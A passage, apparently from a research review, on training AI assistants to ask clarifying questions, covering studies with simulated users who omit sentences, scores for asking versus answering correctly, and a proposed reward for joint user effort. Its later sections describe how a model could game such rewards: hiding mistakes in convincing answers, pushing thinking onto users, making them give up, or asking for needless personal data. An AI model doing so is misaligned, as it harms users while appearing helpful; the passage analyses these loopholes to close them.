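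Training with a less helpful simulated user doesn't automatically produce a better assistant either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some sentences in a simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. They tested agents on customer service for a shop and on travel and restaurant bookings. When 40% of sentences were hidden, a Qwen3.5 4B agent trained on full replies succeeded on 41% of shop tasks, down from 54%, and 75% of booking tasks, down from 86%. An agent trained with 40% of sentences hidden did no better under the same conditions, at 39% and 75%.

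When told that replies might be incomplete, the booking agent asked about five times as often after a gap, but its success rate barely changed. It was poor at recognising what it lacked, and marked as missing about half of the details it had already received. In 150 conversations that had apparently lost a detail, asking once at the right point recovered far more than asking whenever something was hidden.

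Bao and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning gives too vague a signal, because every turn in a conversation gets the same credit, whether the agent asks for a missing date or repeats a failed search. In their method, the agent keeps a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to find it. Training compares turns from different conversations that reached a similar situation and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results.

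With 40% of sentences hidden in both training and testing, the new method raised success on bookings from 72% to 77% for a 2B model and from 75% to 82% for a 4B model. The smaller model's improvement is within ordinary variation between runs, since three runs of one earlier set-up differed by up to 6.1 points. The agents using the new method also started from a small set of worked examples, which the comparison agents didn't have.

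Hidden sentences resemble lost messages more than vague requests, because the simulated user had given the information and could repeat it. A real user may leave something out because they haven't thought about it or don't know the answer.

### Wrong answers after the right decision

A clarifying question wastes the user's time if the assistant can't use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same kind of financial questions that CIGAsk used, and gave separate scores for the decision to ask and the final answer.

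| Result on ambiguous questions, after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly to ask | 68% | 71% |
| Answered correctly, when it had asked | 28% | 18% |
| Did both | 19% | 13% |

Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked for clarification of ambiguous questions. They quickly learned to ask, but their answers improved much less. Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is interpreting the user's response.

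Their figures don't fully separate that problem from bad questions. A model got credit for deciding to ask even if it asked about the wrong thing, and the simulated user then replied only that the question was irrelevant. Some of the wrong answers therefore followed questions that had revealed nothing. To isolate the problem, researchers would have to give each model the correct question and the reply to it, then test only the model's answer.

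Other results also suggest that asking a question and using the reply are partly separate skills. Zhang, Knox and Choi used one model to ask and another to answer. Merging the two lowered Llama 2's overall score from 32.8 to 28.7, and the other models' scores fell by less. Bao and colleagues found that telling an agent which details were missing didn't make it act on them. But the low accuracy isn't inevitable. CIGAsk used the same Qwen model and scored 0.77 on requests where it had asked for clarification. That figure isn't directly comparable with 18%, because it measures overlap with the correct wording and includes some clear requests, but it suggests that rewarding the final answer as well as the question helps.

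### What a reward for joint effort would need

None of these methods rewards a model for reducing the whole joint cost. A reward that did so might look like this:

reward = value of the result − user's effort − λ × assistant's effort − loss of privacy

All four terms would need the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time. As in the protocol for measuring cost shifting, the user's effort would have to include thinking, checking and any time spent finishing the task another way, and the value of the result would have to depend on the user's private goal. Otherwise a model could score well by giving a convincing answer that contains a hidden mistake, or by making the user give up early.

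Thinking is the hardest part of a user's effort to measure, and an assistant could exploit that. Suppose a user wants help with a letter to their landlord, and the assistant asks, "What are your three strongest arguments?" The question takes two seconds to read and the reply might be only 20 words long, but the user could spend ten minutes thinking of it. Finding good arguments may also be what they wanted help with. A simulator that already has a list of arguments would answer at once, so training would count the question as taking little effort.

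An information-gain reward would make this worse. If the assistant asks the user for the arguments, the answer makes the letter they want much easier to predict, so the question earns a high reward. The assistant would earn even more by asking the user to write the opening paragraph. The formula rewards questions by how much the user's reply helps the assistant, and a reply helps most when the user has done the assistant's work.

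One remedy is to reward a question only for information the assistant couldn't have found or worked out itself. The assistant could suggest three arguments from what it knows about housing problems, and ask only whether the heating has failed before. Training could compare each question with the best draft the assistant can write without asking, including any assumptions it states. It could also penalize questions more if they take people longer to answer, using response times from real conversations. Those times would have to come from people with similar knowledge to the user's, since a question a lawyer answers in seconds might take a tenant an hour.

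Other parts of the reward could have loopholes too. A model rewarded for every detail it uncovers may split one question into four or ask for personal information it doesn't need. Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit only details that belong to the original request, but still recommend restricting what an assistant may ask and letting users decline. A penalty on every word could teach a model to leave out a warning, or the reasoning that a user needs to check the answer. The length penalty in *CollabLLM* is capped at 1, so text beyond that point adds no further penalty. Its interactivity score could also favour engaging questions that don't improve the result.

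Developers would therefore have to keep timing real users during training, because a model trained on an estimate of users' effort will tend to leave them the kinds of work that the estimate doesn't count.
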